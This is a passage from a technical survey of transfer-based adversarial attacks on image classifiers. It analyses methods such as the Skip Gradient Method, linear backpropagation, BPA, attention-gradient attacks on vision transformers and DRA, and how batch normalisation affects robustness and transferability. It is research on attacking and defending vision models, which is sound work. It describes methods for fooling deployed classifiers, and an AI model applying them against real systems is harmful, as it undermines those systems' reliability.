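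The benchmark lists Ghost Networks with attacks that use four surrogates and attributes their low score to a lack of diversity among the variants. The comparison may be unfair, because the Ghost Networks result seems to come from ResNet-50 alone. Ghost Networks fool VGG-16 on only 77.4% of images, while the ordinary four-network attack, which uses VGG-16 as a surrogate, fools it on all of them. Their 9.9% success rate against the transformer Swin is also suspiciously low, given that plain MI-FGSM reaches 28.1%. Ghost Networks beat SGM on both VGG-16 and Inception-v3.

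### Low-level features and surrogate-specific gradients

Wu and colleagues believe that SGM works because skip connections expose low-level information, such as edges and textures, that different networks share. They point to DenseNets, where lowering $\gamma$ to about 0.5 increases success but lowering it further reduces success, as one would expect if the attack also needed some high-level information about the class. But they did not measure what kind of features the skip gradient affects.

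The path weights don't fit this explanation very well. A path's weight depends on how many modules it crosses, so SGM gives a path through only the first module the same weight as a path through only the last. Even the path that skips every module in these blocks starts from the gradient of the class scores, computed after a full forward pass, so calling the resulting gradient a gradient of low-level features would be misleading.

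By 2024 the explanation had changed. Yisen Wang and colleagues describe SGM as moving the perturbation from local features to global ones. They base this on maps of which pixels influence DenseNet-121. As $\gamma$ fell from 1 to 0.5, the maps covered more of the image and ResNet-50's confidence in the true class fell, in one example from 16.84% to 0.56%. The comparison used only four images, and the drop in confidence shows that the attack transferred, but not that the broader maps were the reason.

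Another possibility is that residual modules carry a gradient specific to the surrogate. The ResNet-18 experiment supports this for the last modules, since skipping two of them improved transfer. ILA's results also fit this explanation, since disturbing the last layers worked best on the surrogate and poorly on other models. If this were the whole explanation, though, SGM should weaken the attack on the surrogate, because it reduces the gradient that works best on that network.

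Single-step attacks can test this, but ten-step attacks cannot, because they fool the surrogate on nearly every image with or without SGM. At a perturbation budget of 16, SGM raised FGSM's success rate against the surrogate itself from 71.5% to 76.9% on ResNet-152 and from 81.5% to 87.7% on DenseNet-201. It failed to help only at budgets below 2. The residual gradient evidently gives a poor direction for a long step, even on the network it came from.

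Wu and colleagues suggest that the residual gradient becomes inaccurate sooner than the skip gradient as the image moves away from the original. The true gradient would then be best for tiny perturbations and the skip gradient more reliable for larger ones, which matches their results. This would make SGM partly a way of smoothing the attack. The same reasoning underlies linear backpropagation, an attack that ignores some activation functions in the backward pass. However, removing a network's shortcuts hardly changes how similar its gradients are at nearby inputs, which is difficult to reconcile with this explanation.

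### A residual network as an ensemble

The decomposition into paths comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), by Andreas Veit and colleagues. They argue that a residual network acts more like a large collection of shallower networks than like one deep network. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supports this with an experiment on CIFAR-10. A 14-layer network with ten residual modules side by side in each block had an error of 6.42%, compared with 6.61% for an ordinary 110-layer ResNet with the same number of parameters. Depth still mattered somewhat, since an 8-layer version with 23 modules per block had an error of 7.37%.

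*The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) adds that the balance within the ensemble changes during training, mainly through the scale factors in batch normalisation. A module's scale factor determines how much the module contributes to its block. SGM's $\gamma$ makes a similar adjustment, but only in the backward pass. Two surrogates with the same layers could therefore need different values of $\gamma$ if their scale factors differ after training.

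The ensemble view offers a plausible explanation of SGM, though it fits the results on VGG19 better than those on Inception-v3. Attacking several networks improves transfer, and SGM shifts the attack towards the shallower members of the ensemble. This could well help against VGG19, since Wu and colleagues found that shallow ResNets were better surrogates than deep ones for that target. Against Inception-v3, ResNet-18 was no better a surrogate than ResNet-152 under plain PGD, yet SGM still gave ResNet-152 a gain of 18 points.

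Also, an ensemble helps an attacker only if its members make different mistakes. The paths of a residual network share weights and were trained together, so they probably have many quirks in common. ResNet-18 has 8 blocks and 256 paths, while ResNet-101 has 33 blocks and more than eight billion paths. Plain PGD nevertheless transferred about equally well from both, fooling Inception-v3 on 23.23% of images when the attack was crafted on ResNet-18 and 22.98% when it was crafted on ResNet-101.

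### Do more skip connections mean more transfer?

Wu and colleagues also claim that attacks transfer better when the network they are made on has more skip connections. They base this on comparisons within families. In their SGM results, ResNet-34 is a better source network than ResNet-18, ResNet-152 is better than ResNet-101 and ResNet-50, and the larger DenseNets are better than the smaller ones. The order within each family is the same with plain PGD, but most of the gaps are smaller. For example, ResNet-34 leads ResNet-18 by about one point without SGM and by 14.5 points with it.

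The pattern does not hold between families. Plain PGD does no better from ResNet-50 than from ResNet-18, although ResNet-50 has twice as many residual blocks. With SGM, ResNet-34 reaches 43.43% and ResNet-50 only 36.71%, although both have 16 blocks. ResNet-101 has about twice as many blocks as ResNet-34 and still falls five points short of it. Wu and colleagues treat these as separate families because ResNet-50 and deeper ResNets use a different kind of residual module. If the module's design can outweigh having twice as many skip connections, the number of connections is a poor predictor of transfer by itself.

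Within a family, each additional block adds a skip connection, a residual module and depth. A deeper surrogate could gain more from SGM because it has more residual gradient to remove. Separating these causes would require networks of equal depth and similar accuracy with shortcuts around different numbers of layers.

The DenseNets seem to provide the strongest support for the claim, but much of DenseNet-201's lead over ResNet-152 depends on the choice of $\gamma$. DenseNet-201 has about 30 times as many skip connections as ResNet-152, by Wu and colleagues' count, and leads it by 21 points in the eight-surrogate test. That test used $\gamma = 0.5$ for every network, which is the best value for DenseNets but too high for ResNets. When ResNet-152 uses the better value of 0.2, the lead shrinks to 8 points, slightly less than DenseNet-201's lead under plain PGD. Inception-v3 has no skip connections,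 yet SGM improved its attacks on VGG-16 and Inception-v4 by about 15 points each, slightly more than it improved ResNet-50's.

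## Changing the backward pass through activations, pooling and attention

The Skip Gradient Method changes the balance of gradient between the skip connection and the residual module, but not the layers inside the module. Some of those layers block part of the gradient on its way back to the pixels. Several attacks therefore replace these layers' derivatives with ones that let more gradient through, without changing the surrogate's outputs.

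### How ReLU and max-pooling cut off gradient

ReLU has a derivative of 1 for active units, whose input $z$ is positive, and 0 for inactive ones. Suppose a unit has $z = -0.1$ on the clean image, and each increase of 1 in its output raises the loss by 2. A change to the image that adds 1 to $z$ would raise the output to 0.9 and the loss by 1.8, but the gradient through the unit is zero because ReLU is flat at $-0.1$. The gradient is also zero for a unit at $z = -5$, but this is accurate for a change of that size, since adding 1 to $z$ would leave the output at 0.

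The table compares ReLU's derivative with its replacements in two attacks, linear backpropagation (LinBP) and the Backward Propagation Attack (BPA).

| Derivative used | $z = 3$ | $z = -0.1$ | $z = -5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LinBP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BPA | 1.09 | 0.45 | −0.03 |

Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If a 2 by 2 window contains 3.0, 2.9, 1.0 and 0.5, the whole gradient goes to the 3.0. The 2.9 gets none, although raising it by 0.2 would change the output.

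### Linear backpropagation

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that adversarial examples transfer because deep networks behave much like linear models trained on the same data. If this linearity hypothesis is right, a more linear surrogate should produce attacks that transfer better. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) tested this by deleting every ReLU in the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. This made the network less accurate, so they also fine-tuned it. These experiments led to LinBP, which runs the original network forwards and ignores the ReLUs only in the backward pass.

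The table shows success rates at a budget of 0.03, with averages over three other networks calculated from their figures.

| Gradient taken from | FGSM on VGG-19 itself | FGSM on other networks | I-FGSM on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 66.7% | 40.6% | 63.7% |
| ReLUs deleted | 45.0% | 29.0% | 76.4% |
| ReLUs deleted, best amount of fine-tuning | 82.3% | 56.2% | 91.5% |
| LinBP | 92.5% | 57.1% | 91.2% |

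Deleting the ReLUs improved the iterative attack even without fine-tuning. But linearity alone is not enough for good transfer, which peaked after about 80 epochs of fine-tuning and then declined. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. When they froze the early layers during fine-tuning, the network eventually became a worse surrogate than the original. LinBP avoids having to choose when to stop fine-tuning.

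In a residual network, LinBP needs a correction. The simplest kind of block, with a ReLU between two linear layers, has the true derivative $I + W_i M_i W_{i+1}$, where $W_i$ and $W_{i+1}$ are the layers' weights and $M_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Removing $M_i$ usually makes the module's gradient much larger, so the skip connection contributes relatively less. SGM's results suggest that this harms transfer. LinBP therefore uses

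$$I + \alpha_i W_i W_{i+1}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\|W_i M_i W_{i+1}\|}{\|W_i W_{i+1}\|}$$

If the module's gradient has size 2 with the ReLU and 5 without it, $\alpha_i$ is 0.4. The module's gradient keeps its original size but changes direction.

On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues applied LinBP to the last eight of ResNet-50's 16 blocks and ran it for 300 steps at a budget of 0.05. LinBP fooled five other networks on 75.5% of images on average, compared with 38.6% for I-FGSM, 52.1% for SGM and 67.8% for ILA. Using LinBP's result to guide ILA raised the average to 83.6%.

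These results do not show that the linearity hypothesis explains LinBP's success. In the VGG-19 experiment, a single LinBP step fooled VGG-19 itself far better than a true gradient step did. The true gradient must therefore have become inaccurate over a step of 0.03, as SGM's single-step results also suggested. An attack with a better direction for long steps could transfer better even if networks did not resemble linear models.

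LinBP's direction can also be badly wrong. In a targeted attack at 16/255 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, LinBP made the surrogate itself predict the chosen class only 4.3% of the time, compared with almost 100% for PGD. The direction may be accurate enough to move an image out of its class but too crude to move it into a particular one. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, however, LinBP raised targeted transfer from 0.2% to 6.7%.

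### Feature attacks as linear attacks

In their supplement, Guo and colleagues suggest that linearity may also explain attacks on intermediate features. An ordinary attack backpropagates the loss through the later layers $g$, the softmax and the logarithm, which are nonlinear except for the linear layers in $g$. ILA replaces everything after the chosen layer with a dot product, which is linear in the features. The Activation Attack also drops $g$, but its loss is the squared distance to another image's features, which is not linear.

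They offer this only as a possibility worth exploring. FIA fits it well, because its gradient-weighted sum of activations is much like a linear approximation to the class score. ILPD keeps $g$ and its activation functions but shrinks the displacement to a tenth. Fewer ReLUs should switch on or off over that shorter distance. NRDM fits less well, because it also ignores the later layers but did worse than MI-FGSM with VGG-16 as the surrogate.

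### The Backward Propagation Attack

Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, blame the zeros themselves. They argue that ReLU and max-pooling discard information about the loss, and that attacks transfer worse as a result. LinBP restores this information, but treats a unit at −5 like one at −0.1. BPA instead uses the derivative of SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU defined as $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function:

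$$\sigma(z)\,\big(1 + z\,(1 - \sigma(z))\big)$$

This is close to ReLU's derivative for large positive or negative $z$ and changes gradually in between. For max-pooling, BPA shares the gradient among the values $v$ in a window $w$ according to a softmax:

$$\frac{e^{t v_i}}{\sum_{v \in w} e^{t v}}$$

The shares add up to 1, and a larger $t$ concentrates them on the largest value. With $t = 10$, the setting for ResNet-50, the values 3.0 and 2.9 in a window of 3.0, 2.9, 1.0 and 0.5 receive about 73% and 27% of the gradient, and the other two receive almost none. At $t = 0$, each value would receive a quarter.

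The main experiments used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 5,000 ImageNet images, ten steps and a budget of 8/255. These are average success rates against nine other networks, calculated from the individual results:

| Backward pass | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 17.6% | 26.9% |
| LinBP | 29.3% | 35.8% |
| BPA, ReLU change only | 31.0% | 40.1% |
| BPA, max-pooling change only | 21.7% | 34.4% |
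| BPA, both changes | 37.1% | 47.0% |

Most of BPA's lead over LinBP comes from changing the derivative of ResNet-50's only max-pooling layer, which is close to the input. This adds six to seven points on top of the ReLU change. Combining BPA with SGM raises the MI-FGSM average further, to 53.5%, so the two methods are not simply making the same correction.

Wang and colleagues also tested their explanation by deleting random entries of the gradient between ResNet-50's second and third stages. Transfer fell, as they predicted, but surprisingly little. Deleting half the entries lowered the average success rate from 26.7% to 25.2%, and deleting 90% lowered it to 20.1%. The effects of random deletions may partly cancel out over the attack's ten steps, while ReLU keeps blocking the same inactive units. The damage therefore seems to depend more on which entries are missing than on how many.

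The opposite test replaced random zeros in ReLU's derivative with ones. Replacing half of them raised the average to 32.4%, and replacing all of them did no better. For max-pooling, replacing 20% to 30% of the zeros helped most. Replacing all of them lowered the average slightly below that of the true gradient, but raised success against the three adversarially trained networks by about five points. Replacing every zero gives all values in a window the same gradient, which smooths the perturbation and may explain the gain against these networks.

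LinBP's results vary widely between experiments. With VGG-19 as the surrogate on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found that it raised PGD's average only from 14.1% to 15.0%, while BPA reached 29.3%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, LinBP added two points when VGG-19 was the surrogate and a wide residual network was the target. Guo and colleagues had reported a gain of 20 points with the same two architectures and budget. Their attack ran for 100 steps, ten times the usual number in the BPA experiments, which may explain some of the difference.

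### Attention in vision transformers

BPA does not apply directly to standard vision transformers, which lack ReLU and max-pooling. A transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a vector called a token. In each attention module, every token produces a query, a key and a value. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect these for all tokens and $D$ is their length, the module computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad Z = AV$$

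The attention map $A$ determines how much each token takes from every other token's value. A change to the image can affect the output $Z$ by changing the values or the map.

Pay No Attention, an attack by Zhipeng Wei and colleagues, treats the attention map as a constant in the backward pass. Suppose a token's attention weights are 0.7 and 0.3 on two values, 2 and 5, so its output is 2.9. Raising the first value by 0.1 would add 0.07 to the output, and moving 0.02 of the weight from the first value to the second would add 0.06. The attack's gradient includes only the first effect. The full method also updates only a random selection of patches at each step (PatchOut) and rewards larger perturbations.

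Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) scales down the gradients in the attention and feed-forward modules and removes the most extreme ones, on the theory that a few tokens with very large gradients make the attack overfit. Virtual Dense Connection (VDC) instead adds connections that carry gradients from deeper attention maps and feed-forward modules back to earlier layers, without changing the forward pass.

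Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, changed the forward pass instead. Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR) multiplies the entries of some attention maps by random numbers between $1 - d$ and $1 + d$ and applies a second softmax. For ViT-B, a common vision transformer, $d$ is 25, so the factors run from −24 to 26. FPR also blends the output $E_t$ of every attention and feed-forward module with its accumulated output from earlier attack steps:

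$$\hat{E}_t = 0.3\,\hat{E}_{t-1} + 0.8\,E_t$$

Ren and colleagues argue that the random factors also weaken the gradient through the attention map. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and factors of −8 and 15, the second softmax receives −5.6 and 4.5 and puts nearly all the weight on the second token, so its gradient almost vanishes. But this example has only two tokens, while a typical ViT-B has 196 patches. The average weight is then about 0.005, and even a factor of 26 raises it to only 0.13. When attention is spread widely, the second softmax therefore produces a nearly uniform map and erases most of the original pattern.

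The following results are for ten-step attacks on ViT-B at the usual budget of 16. The average covers twelve other networks, half of them transformers.

| Attack on ViT-B | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 50.9% |
| Pay No Attention with PatchOut | 68.8% |
| TGR | 76.9% |
| FPR | 84.3% |

Cutting or disturbing attention gradients helps on ViT-B, but the benefit varies with the surrogate. Pay No Attention with PatchOut gains 18 points over MI-FGSM on ViT-B but only about four on two other transformers, CaiT-S and DeiT-B. If gradients through attention maps were always specific to the surrogate, removing them should help more consistently.

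The amount of gradient removed does not predict transfer either. Ren and colleagues applied several methods to the same five blocks of ViT-B. Pay No Attention, which removes all of the gradient through the attention maps, averaged 60.6%, while FPR's random factors alone reached 80.3% without removing all of it. Blending module outputs over time worked nearly as well as the random factors, although it does not specifically target the attention maps. If the blending happens before the skip connection is added, its factor of 0.8 also weakens the gradient through every module, as SGM does.

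*TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) sets attention gradients to zero beyond a chosen depth, citing earlier studies for the claim that deeper attention maps are the most specific to one network. FPR's best settings for ViT-B, however, include the first two of the model's twelve blocks. Discarding all attention gradients hurt transfer in the SGM experiments on ViT-B, but Pay No Attention still lets gradients through the values.

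In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran these methods on a ViT surrogate but did not run plain MI-FGSM on it, so the results rank the methods without showing how much each one adds. The calculation for the last column excludes the surrogate.

| Attack on ViT | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | PiT | Swin | Published average | Without ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay No Attention with PatchOut | 69.3% | 53.9% | 55.8% | 64.2% | 53.6% | 50.1% |
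| VDC | 74.2% | 59.1% | 64.0% | 73.8% | 59.3% | 55.9% |
| TGR | 80.3% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 61.7% | 58.6% |
| FPR | 83.6% | 70.9% | 54.6% | 71.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

VDC, which adds gradient from attention maps, beats Pay No Attention, which removes it, on all four targets in the table. FPR is the best attack on the convolutional networks VGG-16 and Inception-v3 but the worst on the transformer PiT, where VDC is best. Attention gradients may therefore carry information that transformers share with one another but not with convolutional networks, although the methods' other differences could also explain these results. A direct test would vary only the strength of the attention gradient and compare the effect on transformer and convolutional targets.

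### Following the data distribution

The attacks so far alter the gradient without specifying where it should ideally point. The data-distribution account, which the theory behind SGM also uses, says that it should point away from the training data of the image's class. Let $p(x \mid y)$ be the density of images $x$ within class $y$. The attack should then follow

$$-\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$$

The density depends on the data rather than the surrogate, so networks trained on similar data should share this direction. The joint density $p(x, y)$ also falls fastest in this direction, because $\log p(x, y) = \log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y)$ and $\log p(y)$ does not depend on the image.

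However, leaving the data distribution does not by itself change the label. Suppose each image is a point in the plane, and two equally common classes form round clouds of the same size, centred on (0, 0) and (2, 0). From an image of the first class at (0, 1), the density of that class falls fastest straight up, but moving the image up never brings it closer to the second class. An ideal classifier would still label it correctly. The account therefore holds only if real networks become unreliable far from their training data, and in the same places as each other.

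According to Wang and colleagues, the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) adjusts a trained surrogate so that its attack direction lines up better with the gradient of the joint density. It replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth function with an adjustable sharpness $\beta$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

Softplus has the derivative $\sigma(\beta z)$. With $\beta = 1$, this is 0.48 at $z = -0.1$ and 0.007 at $z = -5$, so units that are nearly active let through far more gradient than units that are firmly off. IAA also multiplies the residual module by a factor $\lambda$, a reweighting similar to SGM's. It uses the data distribution to choose $\beta$ and $\lambda$ by Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier trials to decide what to try next.

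The Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) changes the surrogate's weights rather than its backward pass. It fine-tunes the network to classify images correctly while bringing the gradient of its log-probability for the true class closer to $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$. An ordinary attack on the fine-tuned network should then move images away from their class's distribution.

### Changing weights instead of gradients

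The benchmark ran all four methods with ResNet-50 as the starting network. The last column again excludes it.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained | Published average | Without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| LinBP | 87.7% | 47.5% | 18.9% | 41.3% | 46.6% | 42.1% |
| IAA | 81.7% | 55.2% | 19.5% | 42.1% | 48.1% | 43.7% |
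| BPA | 96.9% | 84.9% | 41.4% | 43.9% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| DRA | 96.8% | 95.0% | 75.3% | 70.8% | 86.4% | 85.8% |

BPA's lead over LinBP is much larger here than in Wang, Tong and He's BPA paper. On Inception-v3 the gap is 37 points, compared with 12 points in that paper's PGD experiments at the same budget. Xiaosen Wang led both BPA and the benchmark, so the benchmark's settings may suit BPA better than LinBP, but the newer ResNet-50 weights could also explain the larger gap.

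DRA is more than 20 points ahead of BPA and also has a large lead against the defences. It raises the adversarially trained model's error from 40.6% to 70.8%, while no other attack in the benchmark's table of model-related methods exceeds 51%. It raises the error of randomised smoothing from 27.4% to 85.7%, while no other attack in the table exceeds 45%.

The benchmark's other retrained surrogates do not consistently beat methods that change gradients, so the purpose of the training evidently matters more than the fact that the weights change. The Meta-Transfer Attack, which trains a surrogate specifically to produce transferable examples, averages 47.0%, about the same as LinBP. The Dark Surrogate Model, which learns from another network's outputs, reaches 58.3%. Model Alignment fine-tunes the surrogate to agree with a second network and reaches 66.1%, almost the same as BPA, which needs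 no training. Adversarial Weight Tuning, which adjusts the weights during the attack, does better, at 74.4%, but is still well below DRA.

The contrast between IAA and DRA is consistent with the data-distribution account. Both methods target nearly the same direction, but IAA can adjust only the activation and the weight of the residual modules, while DRA can adjust the whole network. However, training a network to match the density gradient may also change the features it relies on. This could have made DRA's surrogate more like an adversarially trained network, which would help explain DRA's success against adversarial training.

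Measuring how closely each retrained surrogate's gradient follows the data density would help separate these explanations. If this alignment explains transfer, it should predict transfer even among surrogates that are equally robust to attack. Running BPA on DRA's network would also show whether the backward pass still needs correcting after fine-tuning.

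## How batch normalisation changes robustness and transfer

A surrogate's weights also depend on which layers it had during training. Batch normalisation (BN) is convenient to study because researchers can train the same architecture with and without it and attack both versions in the same way. In the experiments below, networks with BN are usually easier to fool, and adversarial examples made on them fool fewer other networks.

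### Accuracy under noise and small perturbations

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They mostly used VGG networks because that design was developed independently of BN. ResNets and Inception networks were developed alongside BN, so removing it might disrupt other design choices that depend on it.

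Each cell in the table shows accuracy without BN and then with it. The noise is random, and the attack is iterative and white-box.

| Data and network | Clean images | Noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 97.95% → 97.88% | 93.0% → 76.6% | 66.7% → 22.9% |
| SVHN, VGG8 | 92.6% → 94.5% | 83.6% → 78.1% | 27.1% → 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 79% → 73% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
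| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6% → 95.9% | 69% → 58% | 20.3% → 14.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 (top five) | 90.4% → 91.5% | 60.7% → 65.4% | 32.8% → 22.0% |

The MNIST network's single BN layer lowered its accuracy under attack by 44 points but barely changed its clean accuracy. The WideResNet comparison isolates the effect of BN less well, because the version "without" BN still has one BN layer before the classifier. That version uses Fixup, a way of setting the starting weights that lets deep residual networks train with little or no normalisation.

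On ImageNet, BN reduced top-5 accuracy under attack (how often the true class is among the network's five highest scores) by 9 to 11 points for all four VGG depths. Top-1 accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points, because it was already low under attack without BN. Under random noise, BN helped three of the four VGGs and made almost no difference to the fourth.

Galloway and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption. BN lowered every network's accuracy on all four kinds of noise. For VGG13, accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 64.5% to 43.6%. However, the average error over all 19 corruptions rose by only about two points, and BN helped the WideResNet on images with altered contrast, snow and spatter.

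The attacks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were weak by the standards of transfer research. They used perturbation limits of 0.03 and 0.01 on rescaled images, equivalent on the 0 to 255 scale to about 4 for SVHN, 2 for CIFAR-10 and less than 1 for ImageNet.

### Matched networks on ImageNet

In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) made a similar comparison that included ResNets. They ran 20-step PGD with an $L_2$ budget, which limits the perturbation's overall length to 0.25 with pixels between 0 and 1, and with an $L_\infty$ budget, which limits each pixel's change to 1/255. The table again shows accuracy without BN and then with it.

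| Data and network | Clean images | $L_2$ attack | $L_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 71.59% → 73.37% | 15.55% → 6.04% | 1.79% → 0.55% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 72.38% → 74.24% | 16.52% → 6.94% | 2.18% → 0.69% |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 66.51% → 70.50% | 30.44% → 16.79% | 1.24% → 0.14% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.60% → 76.54% | 28.00% → 19.50% | 2.17% → 0.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.15% → 95.60% | 29.24% → 9.15% | 49.33% → 36.37% |

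BN raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness in every row. The $L_\infty$ attack does more damage than the $L_2$ attack on ImageNet but less on CIFAR-10 because the images differ in size. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 1.5, six times the $L_2$ budget. The same change to a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values, has a length of 0.22.

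Removing BN makes a network slightly more robust to small perturbations, but it is not a defence, because hardly any robustness remains at larger budgets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, found that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with BN had only 0.04% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The ResNet-50 without BN in the table had only 2.17% accuracy at 1/255, so it would presumably do little better at 8/255.

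The type of attack can even reverse the ranking of networks with and without BN. Under single-step FGSM at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, VGG16 kept 51.28% accuracy with BN and 23.26% without it. Benz and colleagues explain that the loss of a network with BN is less linear, which weakens a single-step attack. This affects PGD less, so PGD is the better test of whether a nearby adversarial example exists.

The result also depends on which statistics the network uses at test time. In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) replaced the stored averages with statistics from the batch of images under test, and reported that the extra vulnerability disappeared. Their method requires a large batch at test time, which many applications don't have.

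### Instance, layer and group normalisation

Benz and colleagues also replaced BN with each of its three main alternatives. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under the $L_2$ attack.

| Normalisation | ImageNet, ResNet18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.51% / 30.44% | 71.60% / 28.00% | 91.89% / 34.02% |
| Batch | 70.50% / 16.79% | 76.54% / 19.50% | 93.70% / 28.61% |
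| Instance | 63.14% / 14.29% | 67.97% / 13.65% | 90.73% / 13.44% |
| Layer | 68.36% / 19.72% | 71.08% / 17.38% | 92.51% / 28.92% |
| Group | 69.02% / 19.76% | 74.69% / 20.34% | 92.83% / 26.73% |

The network without normalisation was the most robust in all seven combinations of dataset and architecture tested. Instance normalisation was the least robust in six. The exception was ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where group normalisation was the least robust, with 6.43%.

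These results make it unlikely that higher accuracy alone explains the lower robustness. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 has nearly the same clean accuracy with layer normalisation as without any normalisation, but its robustness is more than ten points lower. With instance normalisation it is worse on both measures. Stored averages can't fully explain the drop in robustness either, since layer and instance normalisation don't use them.

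### Networks trained on adversarial examples

BN reduces robustness much less consistently when training includes adversarial examples. Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on adversarial CIFAR-10 images alone and found that BN had no effect on its robustness.

Haotao Wang and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-50 on a mixture of clean and adversarial ImageNet images: an ordinary one with batch normalisation, and a normaliser-free one, which standardises each layer's weights instead of its activations. Without batch normalisation, clean accuracy rose from 59.28% to 74.06%, and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 13.57% to 22.45% (23.56% in the paper's abstract). Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, accuracy rose less, from 6.23% to 9.36%.

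In a third experiment, BN was the most robust of four normalisation methods. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, trained ResNet-18s on adversarial CIFAR-10 images. The network with BN kept 52.16% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.66% for group, 45.44% for layer and 42.76% for instance normalisation. The comparison did not include a network without normalisation.

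### Attacks between VGG networks

A network can appear robust because its gradients mislead the attacker, a problem known as gradient masking. To try to rule this out for the VGGs without BN, Galloway and colleagues made adversarial examples on VGG-11, with and without BN, and tested them on deeper VGGs. If the version without BN had misleading gradients, attacks made on it should transfer poorly.

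The test ran ten steps of I-FGSM on 2,048 images, changing each pixel by at most about 3 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table shows the target models' accuracy on the attacked images, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Target | Surrogate: VGG-11 without BN | Surrogate: VGG-11 with BN |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 without BN | 37.8% | 58.2% |
| VGG-13 with BN | 42.9% | 45.0% |
| VGG-16 without BN | 43.8% | 61.6% |
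| VGG-16 with BN | 49.6% | 54.1% |
| VGG-19 without BN | 47.9% | 64.4% |
| VGG-19 with BN | 53.8% | 58.7% |

Attacks made with the surrogate without batch normalisation (BN) work better against every target, including those with BN. This surrogate's gradients are clearly useful to an attacker. The white-box attack also worked, reducing VGG-11's accuracy to 1.2% without BN and 0.3% with it.

The table is weaker evidence that BN makes a target easier to fool. Galloway and colleagues point out that attacks from a surrogate without BN on a target with BN work better than attacks in the opposite direction. That comparison changes both networks, so the whole difference could arise because the network without BN is a better surrogate. When averaged over the two surrogates, the accuracy of VGG-16 and VGG-19 under attack is about the same with BN as without it. Only VGG-13 is clearly easier to fool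 with BN, by about four points.

### Transfer to other architectures

Benz and colleagues report the largest measured effects on transfer. They used a VGG19 and a ResNet-50 as surrogates to attack six ImageNet networks. Their published averages include the surrogate's own architecture, where success is close to 100%, so the averages below cover only the other five targets. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image, and TI-FGSM averages gradients over shifted copies.

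| Attack | VGG19 with BN | VGG19 without BN | ResNet-50 with BN | ResNet-50 without BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 41.6% | 57.8% | 69.1% | 88.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 55.4% | 68.0% | 79.4% | 90.9% |
| DI-FGSM | 56.8% | 66.3% | 89.4% | 96.4% |
| TI-FGSM | 52.1% | 63.2% | 72.8% | 90.1% |

In these experiments, BN in the surrogate lowers transfer by a wide margin. Attacks transferred better from the surrogate without BN in 39 of the 40 comparisons. The exception was DI-FGSM from ResNet-50 to VGG19, which succeeded on 96.9% of images when the surrogate had BN and 95.8% when it didn't. Both rates are so high that the difference means little.

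The effect was greatest on Inception-v3, the hardest target. I-FGSM fooled it on 34.2% of images when run from ResNet-50 with BN, and on 72.1% when run from ResNet-50 without BN. Keeping BN and switching to a better attack helped less, with success rates of 50.7% for MI-FGSM and 59.8% for DI-FGSM. Averaged over the five targets, though, I-FGSM without BN did about as well as DI-FGSM with BN.

Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. With ResNet18 as the surrogate, I-FGSM fooled six other networks on an average of 71.4% of images with BN and 89.6% without. Benz and colleagues report 67.8% and 90.9% for TI-FGSM in their supplement.

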